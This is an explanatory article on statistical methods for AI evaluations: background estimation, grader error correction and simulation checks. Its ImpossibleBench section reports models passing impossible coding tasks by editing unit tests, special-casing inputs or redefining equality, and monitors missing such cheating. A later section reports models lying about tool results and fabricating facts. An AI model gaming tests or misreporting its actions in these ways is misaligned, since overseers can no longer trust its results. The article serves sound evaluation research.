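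Cousins and colleagues assume in their calculations that τ is known exactly. Williams (2015), in *Searching for a particle of unknown mass and lifetime*, instead treats the ratio as another unknown, with a bell curve around its best estimate. A rough formula for the combined error on the expected background *b*, given *n* control successes, is

(error on *b* / *b*)² = 1/*n* + (error on τ / τ)²

With 12 control successes and a 30% uncertainty on τ, the expected background is 4 ± 1.7. Ten times as many control runs would reduce the error only to about 1.25, and adding more could not bring it below 1.2.

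Evaluators therefore have to choose between a few control runs that are very similar to the target runs and many that are less similar. Williams faces the same choice when looking for a new particle at a particular mass, because he estimates the background from events at slightly lower and higher masses. A wider range contains more events, but the background is less likely to change steadily across it. His rule of thumb is to widen the range as long as the scaling uncertainty stays around 10%, which typically reduces the search's sensitivity by at most 10 to 20%. AI evaluators could likewise add control runs from related tasks until the uncertainty in τ outweighs the gain from a larger count.

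### Tasks with no honest solution

One way to ensure that the capability can't cause a pass is to give the model tasks that nobody can solve honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this for programming, using bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. In both collections, an answer passes if it satisfies a set of unit tests, which are short programs that check what the code does. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 change these tests to contradict the written instructions. In one puzzle, for example, the correct output for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Code that follows the instructions fails, so a pass means that the model satisfied the tests by violating the instructions.

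Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so that ordinary code can't pass both. Each version has 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench. For the SWE-bench tasks, they checked that both the original correct fix and an empty fix failed the altered tests. They removed the tasks where either fix passed, which were 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not run this check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

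The models could read and edit the tests and make up to ten submissions. They were told not to modify the tests and to stop if a test looked wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, though with a simpler scaffold. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison returned true.

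These rates depend heavily on the set-up. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, changing the prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. Scores on the original tasks showed no statistically significant difference between prompts, so evaluators who looked only at those scores would not have noticed the change in background. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also lowered scores earned without cheating. When models could end a SWE-bench run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Control runs are therefore useful only if they have the same prompt, permissions and number of attempts as the target runs.

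Even then, the cheating rate on impossible tasks isn't the background rate on ordinary ones. Suppose a model can honestly solve 70 of 100 coding tasks and cheats successfully on half of all impossible tasks. If it cheated at the same rate on the 30 tasks it can't solve, it would falsely pass 15 of them. That is probably an overestimate, because Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, and the tasks a model can't solve honestly are mostly hard. A task with an altered test also contains a contradiction that the model can see, unlike an ordinary hard task.

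Impossible tasks also miss some kinds of background. A model that submits the original fix from memory will fail the altered test because that fix no longer passes. The 15 false passes would therefore include exploits of the scorer but no memorised answers, so evaluators would have to estimate the effect of memorisation separately.

Another option is to look for cheating directly in the target runs, but this can badly undercount it. When Zhong and colleagues gave two AI monitors transcripts of known cheating, the monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, Opus 4.1 justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted that explanation.

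### Repaired networks and earlier models

Closing every security hole in the invented network also leaves the model without an honest solution, but this control still counts successes that come from answers leaked online. It overestimates the background if the evaluators miss a hole. If 3 of the 12 control successes were real intrusions through a missed hole, the expected background would be 3, not 4.

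The repair can also change how the model behaves. A model that can't get in may give up early, which leaves less time for lucky guesses, or it may spend the rest of the run looking for a shortcut. The effect of letting GPT-5 flag a task suggests such changes matter a lot. Evaluators can compare how long the two sets of runs last and how often the model gives up, and include in τ any difference they find.

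An earlier model can serve as the control on the same tasks only if it lacks the capability and produces false successes at the same rate as the newer model, or at a rate that differs by a known factor. ImpossibleBench shows that this factor can vary widely. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's o3 cheated 49% of the time and its successor GPT-5 54%, so o3 would have been a good control. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with the strictest prompt, o3 cheated 33% of the time and GPT-5 1%, so using o3 as the control would have overstated GPT-5's background by a factor of 33.

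Adjusting for capability doesn't solve this. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models that cheat about equally often can also do so in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, each in at least 14% of cases, while the Claude models edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. Making the tests read-only would therefore remove most of a Claude model's background but much less of GPT-5's.

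Using two controls helps because each fails in a different way. If repaired networks and an earlier model lead to similar expected backgrounds, the same mistake is unlikely to have produced both. If the expected backgrounds are 4 and 9, evaluators should use that whole range when testing for an excess until they can explain the difference.

### The four-region method

Evaluators can sometimes measure τ instead of simulating it. Physicists do this with the four-region (ABCD) method. They sort events by two yes-or-no features, chosen so that the features are independent in the background and the signal has only one of the four combinations.

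In the invented example, the first feature could be whether the security holes are open, and the second whether the log contains any attack commands. A real intrusion requires both. Suppose the recorded successes divide like this:

| | Attack commands in the log | No attack commands |
|---|---|---|
| Holes open (1,000 target runs) | 10 | 2 |
| Holes closed (3,000 control runs) | 6 | 6 |

With the holes closed, there were as many false successes with attack commands as without them. If the same is true with the holes open, the 2 successes without attack commands imply about 2 false successes among the 10 with them. In general, if *A* is the background in the cell that contains the signal, *B* the count in the other target cell, and *C* and *D* the control counts with and without attack commands, then

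*A* = *B* × *C* / *D* = 2 × 6 / 6 = 2

The estimated signal is again 8, but this time the evaluators measured τ instead of assuming a value. They used the successes without attack commands, 6 in the control runs and 2 in the target runs. The statistical error is large because the estimate depends on three small counts. The estimated background in the signal cell is 2 ± 1.8, so the method is useful only with many more false successes.

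The method fails if the features are related in the background. Closed holes might make the model keep attacking for longer, so that more of its false successes in control runs follow attack commands. If half of the false successes followed such commands in the control runs but only a third did in the target runs, the true background in the signal cell would be 1, not 2. The method also fails if signal gets into one of the other cells, as it might if a genuine intrusion used commands that the log filter doesn't recognise as an attack.

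Less obviously, the formula can fail when the background is a mixture, even if the two features are independent within each kind of background. In a separate invented case, leaked answers cause 4 false successes in the target runs and 4 in the control runs, and three quarters of them follow attack commands. Grading errors cause 4 in the target runs and 12 in the control runs, and a quarter of them follow attack commands. In total, the target runs have 4 false successes with attack commands and 4 without, and the control runs have 6 with and 10 without. The formula predicts 4 × 6 / 10 = 2.4 false successes in the signal cell, but the true number is 4. Evaluators can avoid this error by applying the formula to each kind separately, if they can tell the kinds apart from the logs.

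Williams avoids a similar assumption in his particle search. Some tests work only if the background particles' lifetimes follow the same pattern at neighbouring masses, which is hard to check with few events. He divides the events into short-lived and long-lived groups and estimates the background separately in each. Evaluators with enough data can also check the independence assumption by running a closure test in a region with no signal.

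### The CRESST-II excess

In 2011 the dark-matter experiment CRESST-II reported an excess over background that disappeared when the experimenters rebuilt part of the detector. CRESST-II uses very cold crystals to look for WIMPs, hypothetical dark-matter particles that would occasionally hit an atomic nucleus. A hit deposits a little energy and produces very little light, which distinguishes it from most radioactivity. Angloher, Bauer and colleagues (2011), in *Results from 730 kg days of the CRESST-II Dark Matter Search*, reported 67 events that looked like such hits. In their best fit, background accounted for about 42 events and WIMPs for about 29, an excess with a significance of 4.7 standard deviations. The fit also had to match control data, so the total isn't exactly 67.

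They estimated most of the background from control data. The neutron estimate shows how much can depend on the choice of τ. A neutron can set off several detectors at once, which a WIMP would practically never do, and the experiment recorded three such events. Calibration with a radioactive neutron source produced 3.8 single hits for every multiple hit, which implies 11.4 single hits in the search data. For neutrons from cosmic rays, the ratio was about 0.5, which implies 1.5. The fit combined the two kinds and gave 7.5 single hits, with an error of about 6.

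The more serious problem was the metal clamps that held the crystals. Radioactive polonium on the clamps decays into a lead nucleus and an alpha particle. If the lead nucleus hits the crystal and the clamp absorbs the alpha particle, the event can look like a WIMP. Angloher and colleagues counted 89 lead events at energies too high for WIMPs and extrapolated down to the energies of interest. They justified this with a simulation of decays in the clamps, in which the number of lead events did not rise much at low energies. They estimated from the fit that 15 events came from lead. They also argued that even a severe underestimate of the lead background could hardly explain the excess, because the energies of lead events were distributed differently from those of a WIMP signal.

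Kuźniak, Boulay and Pollmann (2012), in *Surface roughness interpretation of 730 kg days CRESST-II results*, challenged the simulation for treating the clamps as perfectly smooth. When they simulated rough surfaces, the bumps absorbed some of the energy and moved more events into the search region. τ, the ratio of control events to background events in the search region, was 2.46 for a smooth surface, as low as 0.89 for a rough one, and 1.31 for the roughness that best matched the data. At that best-matching ratio, the same 89 control events would mean 68 background events in the search region, compared with 36 for a smooth surface in their model.

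The figure of 68 is too high to take literally, since the original fit left only about 44 events for lead and WIMPs together. Kuźniak and colleagues described their estimate as qualitative and said it was unclear whether the clamps could explain the whole excess. But they showed that the metal's roughness, which the original simulation left out, could change the background by more than the claimed signal. The significance of 4.7 standard deviations was calculated without allowing for that possibility. The argument from the energy distribution did not help either, because roughness changes the distribution too.

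CRESST then changed the detector so that the experiment no longer depended on this calculation. Strauss, Angloher and colleagues (2014), in *A detector module with highly efficient surface-alpha event rejection*, describe a detector that holds the crystal with sticks of the same light-emitting material. Every surface facing the crystal now gives off light when an alpha particle hits it, so experimenters can recognise and exclude these decays. Angloher, Bento and colleagues (2014), in *Results on low mass WIMPs using an upgraded CRESST-II detector*, did not find the excess again, and their events were consistent with ordinary electron and gamma-ray background. The data came from one detector over a short period, but they ruled out the lighter of the two WIMP masses that would have fitted the 2011 excess.

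Testing the heavier mass took more data. *The CRESST Dark Matter Search* (2015) considers the WIMP explanation largely ruled out but says that more data are needed to identify the source of the excess. *The Past and Future of Light Dark Matter Direct Detection* (2015), a review, attributes the excess to the clamps. If AI evaluators suspect that a leaked file or a weak scorer explains an excess, they can often follow CRESST's example, and more easily, by removing the suspected cause and repeating the target runs instead of arguing about τ.

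### Trends as a background for claims of novelty

When the claim is that a model is further ahead than steady progress would explain, the background is instead the performance expected of an ordinary new model. Evaluators usually estimate it by fitting a trend to earlier models' results. The fitted curve acts as a transfer factor, converting those results into an expectation for the new model.

AISI fits a trend to models' time horizons on hacking tasks, measured at an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. It estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and in May AISI said it was too early to tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

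If the horizon doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* months. Over a year, a doubling time of 8 months gives a factor of 2.8, and one of 4.7 months gives 5.9. A fourfold increase in a year would be above the 8-month trend and below the 4.7-month trend. AISI checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time. This gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that excludes the 8 months it had estimated three months earlier. The check tests whether one result dominates the fit, but not whether the rate of progress is constant.

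Predictions also become less certain the further they go beyond the data. For a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, the standard error of a prediction for a new model at time *t* is

*s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*t* − *m*)² / *S*)

Here *s* is the typical scatter of models around the line, *n* is the number of models, *m* is their average release date, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each release date and *m*. The last term comes from uncertainty about the slope. For example, if six models were released three months apart, the standard error would be about 1.1*s* in the middle of the data, 1.5*s* at six months after the last release, and 1.9*s* at a year after it.

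Suppose the line reaches one hour at the last of these six models, and a new model released six months later has a horizon of 4 hours. An 8-month doubling time predicts 1.7 hours. If models typically differ from the line by a factor of 1.5, the new model is 2.1 standard deviations above the prediction based on scatter alone, or 1.4 if we include the uncertainty of the line. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the prediction is 2.4 hours, and the new model is 0.8 standard deviations above it, again including the line's uncertainty. The formula also assumes that progress is exponential, so it doesn't account for changes in the growth rate.

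The starting date can matter as much as the length of the extrapolation. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research found that offensive cyber capability has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. These rates correspond to growth by a factor of 2.3 and 4.3 a year, respectively. Recent models look more exceptional when the trend starts earlier. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months uses a trend starting in late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. That is a sensible reason to start there, but anyone who picks the date after seeing the new result can influence the conclusion. It is safer to fix the date in advance and report how the answer changes with other dates.

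The trend fit should also exclude the new model, for the same reason that control runs should exclude signal. Including the new model always makes it look less unusual. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. The difference is small here, but it would be larger in a fit to fewer models.

Test conditions also have to match. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates what recent models can do but keeps them comparable with earlier ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with it, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the results can't show how far above the trend the two models are.

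AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks. Errors in those timings would mainly affect the newest models, since weaker ones rarely finish such tasks. If the long tasks take experts less time than AISI thinks, part of the jump is measurement error. Timing more people on those six tasks would help check this without rerunning any models.

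## Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

A language model used as a grader misses some runs that show the behaviour and flags some that don't. Its sensitivity is the share of runs with the behaviour that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of runs without the behaviour that it flags. When the behaviour is rare, nearly all runs lack it, so even a very low false-positive rate can mean that most of the flagged runs are mistakes.

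### Why false flags outnumber real cases

In another hypothetical case, a grader reads a million transcripts, and 1 in 10,000 shows the behaviour. The grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 80 of the 100 real cases and about 1,000 of the 999,900 others. Only 7% of its flags are correct, although it classifies 99.9% of all transcripts correctly. Perfect sensitivity would catch the other 20 real cases but leave the 1,000 false flags.

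Companies that monitor their products with AI graders have run into this problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. Pinterest therefore words its grader's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptable. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a report on the graders of an educational AI product, found that a false-positive rate of 1% was enough for false positives to outnumber real failures once those became rare.

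A judge's false positives can also distort research on very rare outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests and counted a response as harmful if an automated judge scored it at least 0.75 out of 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one such response to 74% of the requests. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, it would flag at least one response to about 63% of requests that never produced a harmful one. Its real error rate was probably lower, because Olmo-3-7B had a flagged response to only 17.9% of the requests, which rules out a uniform false-positive rate much above 2 in 100,000 for that model. However, the judge may have erred more often on Llama's responses.

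### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If evaluators know both error rates, they can work back from the flagged rate to the true one. Let *θ* be the true rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. The flagged rate *p* is then

*p* = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

Rearranging gives *p* − *f* = *θ*(*s* − *f*), and so

*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. AI researchers have recently applied it to language-model graders.

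In the invented network example, the 12 flags in 3,000 control runs give a false-positive rate of 0.4%. That rate includes leaked answers as well as grading mistakes, because the claim is about intrusion. The scorer also misses any run in which the model reads the file but doesn't quote it in its answer. Suppose this lowers its sensitivity to 80%. With 1.2% of target runs flagged, the true rate is

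(1.2% − 0.4%) / (80% − 0.4%) = 1.0%

That is about 10 real intrusions in 1,000 runs, of which the scorer recorded 8. If the false-positive rate were 1.0% instead of 0.4%, the estimate would fall from 1.0% to about 0.25%. The sensitivity matters much less, since lowering it from 80% to 60% would only raise the estimate to 1.3%.

The formula breaks down when the flagged rate is below the false-positive rate, because the estimate becomes negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different peer reviewers were similar, with a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Whenever the flagged rate fell below 3.2%, the corrected estimate became zero. Such a zero means the grader is too noisy to measure the rate, not that there are no real cases. A grader that misses too many real cases can leave the formula with nothing to correct. *Catching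 One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with a sensitivity of roughly 20% that flagged nothing in one batch of an AI agent's conversations.

Evaluators also have to check what a published "false-positive rate" means. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses the term for the share of a classifier's flags that were wrong, based on human review of 600 flagged posts. That share was 12% for high-confidence flags and 41.1% for medium-confidence ones. It is useful, but the formula needs the share of negative cases that get flagged. In the million-transcript case, 93% of the flags are wrong, while the false-positive rate is 0.1%.

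### How well the false-positive rate must be known

Evaluators estimate the false-positive rate *f* from negatives, which are runs known not to show the behaviour. With *m* correctly labelled negatives, the standard error is √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*). For the 3,000 control runs it is 0.12 percentage points, which is small compared with the excess of 0.8 points in the network example.

A smaller excess requires far more data. Suppose the target runs have a flagged rate of 0.5%, only 0.1 points above the false-positive rate of 0.4%. For a Z-value of 3, the standard error must be a third of 0.1 points:

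*m* = 0.004 × 0.996 / (0.001 / 3)² ≈ 36,000

This assumes that the flagged rate in the target runs has no error of its own. With equal numbers of target runs and negatives, evaluators would need about 81,000 of each.

Control runs supply negatives without anyone reading the transcripts, but real cases are harder to collect. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) had people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark where that many existed. Even so, the target of 100 confirmed cases was difficult to reach, and the sensitivity estimates had wide intervals.

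### Carrying both errors into the interval

An interval for the true rate has to include the error on the flagged rate and on both grader rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate as

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of target runs, *m*₀ the number of labelled negatives and *m*₁ the number of labelled real cases. If the evaluators in the network example measured the sensitivity on 50 real cases, the standard error of the 1.0% estimate would be 0.46 percentage points. The target runs would account for 88% of the variance and the estimate of the false-positive rate for 10%. With 100,000 target runs and the same rates, the standard error would fall only to 0.17 points, and the estimate of the false-positive rate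 would account for three quarters of the variance.

The formula is unreliable for small counts, so Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. Their 95% interval for the network example runs from about 0.3% to 2.2%. They also give an approximate rule for dividing the labelling effort, which here gives about 12 negatives for each real case.

A bootstrap gives an interval without the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* repeated its calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of the reviewed papers and new values for both error rates, and took the interval from the spread of the answers. It resampled whole papers instead of single pairs because pairs from the same paper are related. AI evaluators who run each task many times should resample whole tasks for the same reason.

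### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects for the grader's mistakes without estimating its two error rates. People label a random sample of runs that the grader has also scored. The evaluators then take the share of the other runs that the grader flagged and subtract its average error in the labeled sample.

Suppose the grader flags 1.2% of 100,000 runs in a larger version of the network test, and people label another 5,000 runs chosen at random. In those 5,000, the grader flags 60 runs, of which 40 are real intrusions, and misses 10 other intrusions. It flags 60 runs where people found 50 intrusions, so its rate is 0.2 percentage points too high and the corrected estimate is 1.0%. The standard error is 0.115 percentage points, compared with 0.14 from the human labels alone.

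A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader's verdicts an adjustable weight *λ*:

*θ* = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (grader's rate on the other runs − grader's rate in the sample)

The estimate matches the calculation above when *λ* = 1 and ignores the grader when *λ* = 0. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), it is unbiased for any fixed *λ* even if the grader is biased, and a suitable *λ* makes its variance no larger than that of an estimate from the human labels alone. In this example, the best *λ* is about 0.63, which lowers the standard error to 0.10 points, about as much as doubling the number of human labels would.

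The method helps much less when the behaviour is rarer. In the case with a million transcripts, a random sample of 5,000 would contain half a real case and five false flags on average. With *λ* = 1, the standard error would be about three times that of human labels alone. Even the best *λ* would reduce the variance by only 6%, and nobody could estimate it from a sample with hardly any real cases.

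Researchers disagree about which method to prefer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared PPI++ and Rogan-Gladen on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two AI answers. With 10% of the votes as labels, the 90% intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, while those from Rogan-Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which made the Rogan-Gladen intervals nearly useless.

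Lee and colleagues also tested Rogan-Gladen on Arena votes, and their 95% intervals contained the true value 95 to 99% of the time. But none of the seven judges they assessed on Arena was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat using the same number of human labels alone. They still prefer Rogan-Gladen because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it does not become biased if real cases are more or less common in the labelled set than in the target runs, provided that the grader's two error rates stay the same.

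So PPI++ is the better choice when the labelled runs are a random sample of the target runs, and Rogan-Gladen is better when they come from control runs or a set with extra real cases. Neither comparison covered truly rare behaviour. Chen and colleagues simulated true rates from 10% to 90%, and Lee and colleagues' lowest nonzero rate was 5%.

### Why a new model can change the error rates

Reusing error rates from an earlier model saves labels, but the grader may not make the same mistakes on the new model's transcripts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but a Mistral Large judge's raw verdicts put it 13 points behind. Applying Rogan-Gladen with one set of error rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95%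 interval from 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 15 points.

The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Youden's J, the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Fiedler recommends comparing J between models before using the same error rates for them, but warns that similar values don't guarantee a good result.

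When a behaviour is rare, J can barely change even though the false-positive rate has changed enough to matter. If the false-positive rate in the network example rises from 0.4% to 1.0%, J falls only from 0.796 to 0.790, but the true rate implied by a 1.2% flag rate falls from 1.0% to 0.25%. Evaluators of rare behaviour should therefore compare the false-positive rates directly. Fiedler's checklist also asks for the two rates separately.

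A more capable model could well raise the false-positive rate. Dobi and colleagues report that the grader's false positives at Pinterest are usually borderline cases and rarely harmless content. A model that gets halfway through the network and then writes a confident report probably produces more borderline transcripts than a weaker one that gives up after two commands. Evaluators therefore need new control runs for each new model, even if the grader has not changed.

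### When two-stage review is cheaper

If the grader flags few transcripts, people can read all of them, and the evaluators no longer need to know its false-positive rate. In the case with a million transcripts, reading the 1,080 flagged ones would identify the 80 real cases. Evaluators would need about 1.4 million labelled negatives to establish the same excess at Z = 3 by statistical correction.

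Two-stage review requires one careful reading per flag, while correction requires enough known negatives to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. Review usually takes less work when the behaviour is rare. Correction can take less work when control runs are easy to produce and the grader flags many thousands of transcripts. It may also be the only option when reading a transcript can't show whether a flag is correct, as when the model may have memorised the answer.

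At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate. They apply the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the network example, the false-positive rate is a third of the measured rate. When the measured rate rises suddenly, they rerun the grader on the same items and have experts check only the flags that contribute most to the rise.

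Human readers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the 1,000 false flags, 10 of the 90 confirmed cases would be false. They probably make mistakes more often on flagged transcripts than on random ones, because the grader selects the most misleading transcripts.

A second AI grader can reduce how much people have to read. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* describes panels of judges that stop as soon as one judge passes the output, so most outputs need only one call. But each added judge can also miss real cases. If two judges each catch 80% of real cases and their misses are independent, both will catch only 64%.

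Evaluators can also apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to only the cases that pass a first filter. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) did this to count pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports, where about 1 report in 1,000 was relevant, but 78% of those that passed the filter were. With a sensitivity of about 80%, an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate would shift an estimate of 78% by about 0.3 points. If the correction were applied to all the reports, the same error would shift the estimate by 1.25 points, about 12 times the true rate.

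To estimate a success rate, evaluators also have to count the real cases that the first stage missed. Randomly sampling the unflagged transcripts is a poor way to find them. In the example with a million transcripts, 20 real cases remain among nearly 999,000 unflagged transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them 98% of the time, and the evaluators would then estimate 80 real cases in total. In most of the remaining 2%, the sample would contain one real case, which would be scaled up to about 1,000 and raise the estimate to about 1,080. Over many samples, the estimates would average the correct 100, but each one would be off by at least 20%.

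Evaluators can insert transcripts that are known to show the behaviour and count how many the grader flags. If it flags 80% of them, then 80 confirmed cases among the natural transcripts imply 100 in total. The inserted transcripts may be easier to recognise than the natural ones, in which case the true total is higher.

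## Checking the simulation against reality

Even a perfect grader gives a misleading result if the simulation behind the count is wrong. Evaluators can check a simulation by testing the background estimate where no signal exists, by replaying a model whose real behaviour they know, by testing whether a discriminator can distinguish simulated runs from real ones, and by varying the simulator's assumptions. Unlike a proton in a physics experiment, a language model might recognise the simulation and behave differently.

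### Closure tests

A closure test applies the background estimate to runs that cannot contain any signal and compares the prediction with the observed count. The method comes from particle physics, and AI evaluators could adopt it with little change. In the invented example, they could build a third set of networks that leave most of the security holes open but keep the protected file on a machine that no attack can reach. The model can make progress on these networks, as it can in the target runs, but it can't succeed legitimately. Based on the 3,000 control runs, the evaluators would expect 4 recorded successes in 1,000 runs on these networks.

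If the scorer records 4, the estimate passes, but such small numbers make the test weak. The prediction has an error of about 1.2 and a count of 4 has an error of about 2, so the difference between them has an error of about 2.3. The evaluators would suspect a problem only if they saw 9 or more. If the true background were 8, double the prediction, they would still see fewer than 9 about 59% of the time. With ten times as many runs of both kinds, the prediction would be 40, the error on the difference would be about 7, and a true background of 80 would be obvious. Physicists commonly add any remaining disagreement to the systematic uncertainty.

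A closure test can also pass because the data contain the same mistake as the estimate. If the CRESST-II physicists had tested their method on simulated decays from smooth clamps, it would have passed, since the method assumed smooth clamps too. Only data from real, rough clamps could have exposed the error. Similarly, the third set of networks won't reveal a stray copy of the file that exists only in the target networks.

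### Replaying a model whose real behaviour is known

If people have already used a model outside tests, evaluators can run it through the simulation and compare the simulated rate of a behaviour with the real rate. OpenAI did this as part of forecasting how a new ChatGPT model would behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the work in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast misbehaviour rather than capabilities, but they also had to estimate real counts from simulated ones.

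The researchers started from real conversations between users and the model then in service, with identifying details removed. They picked user messages at random and deleted everything that came after each one. The new model then wrote the next reply, and a GPT-5 grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's result. The share of replies it flagged was the forecast. An automated audit also searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour missing from the list. After the release, the same grader labelled the new model's real conversations for comparison.

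The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them came from GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, programming agents, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their results apply only to the remaining traffic.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the team made the final forecasts without knowing the outcomes, though it didn't make all of them before the model was in use. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team made the comparison in retrospect.

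Some of the results for GPT-5.4 were close and others were far off:

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had registered three hypotheses. One was that the simulation would forecast better than simply assuming that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. The data did not support this (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast *p* by how improbable it made the outcome, using the formula

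−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

where *K* is the number of flagged replies out of *N*, and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but worse on average. This measure gives most weight to large misses on common behaviours, and the misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking were enough to decide the result. Without those two categories, the simulation would have won. But excluding them would be unfair, because a single success, on lying about tools, contributed about as much in the simulation's favour as the worst miss did against it.

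Another hypothesis was that the simulation would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The simulation did better in 6 of the 9 categories where the team could compare the two (p = 0.047). However, after seeing the outcomes, the team had found and corrected an error that made the Challenging Prompts forecasts look worse than they were. The p-value was 0.006 before the correction, and the team says the result should not count as confirmatory.

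They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in GPT-5.4 at a rate of about 3 or more per 100,000 conversations, and the audit of real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the total risk of missing one would be up to 5%. This calculation assumes that the audit catches everything that appears at least 10 times. The only evidence for that assumption comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit, applied in retrospect, would have found it before that model's release.

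The simulation was better at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates. This is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

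### Splitting the error into its causes

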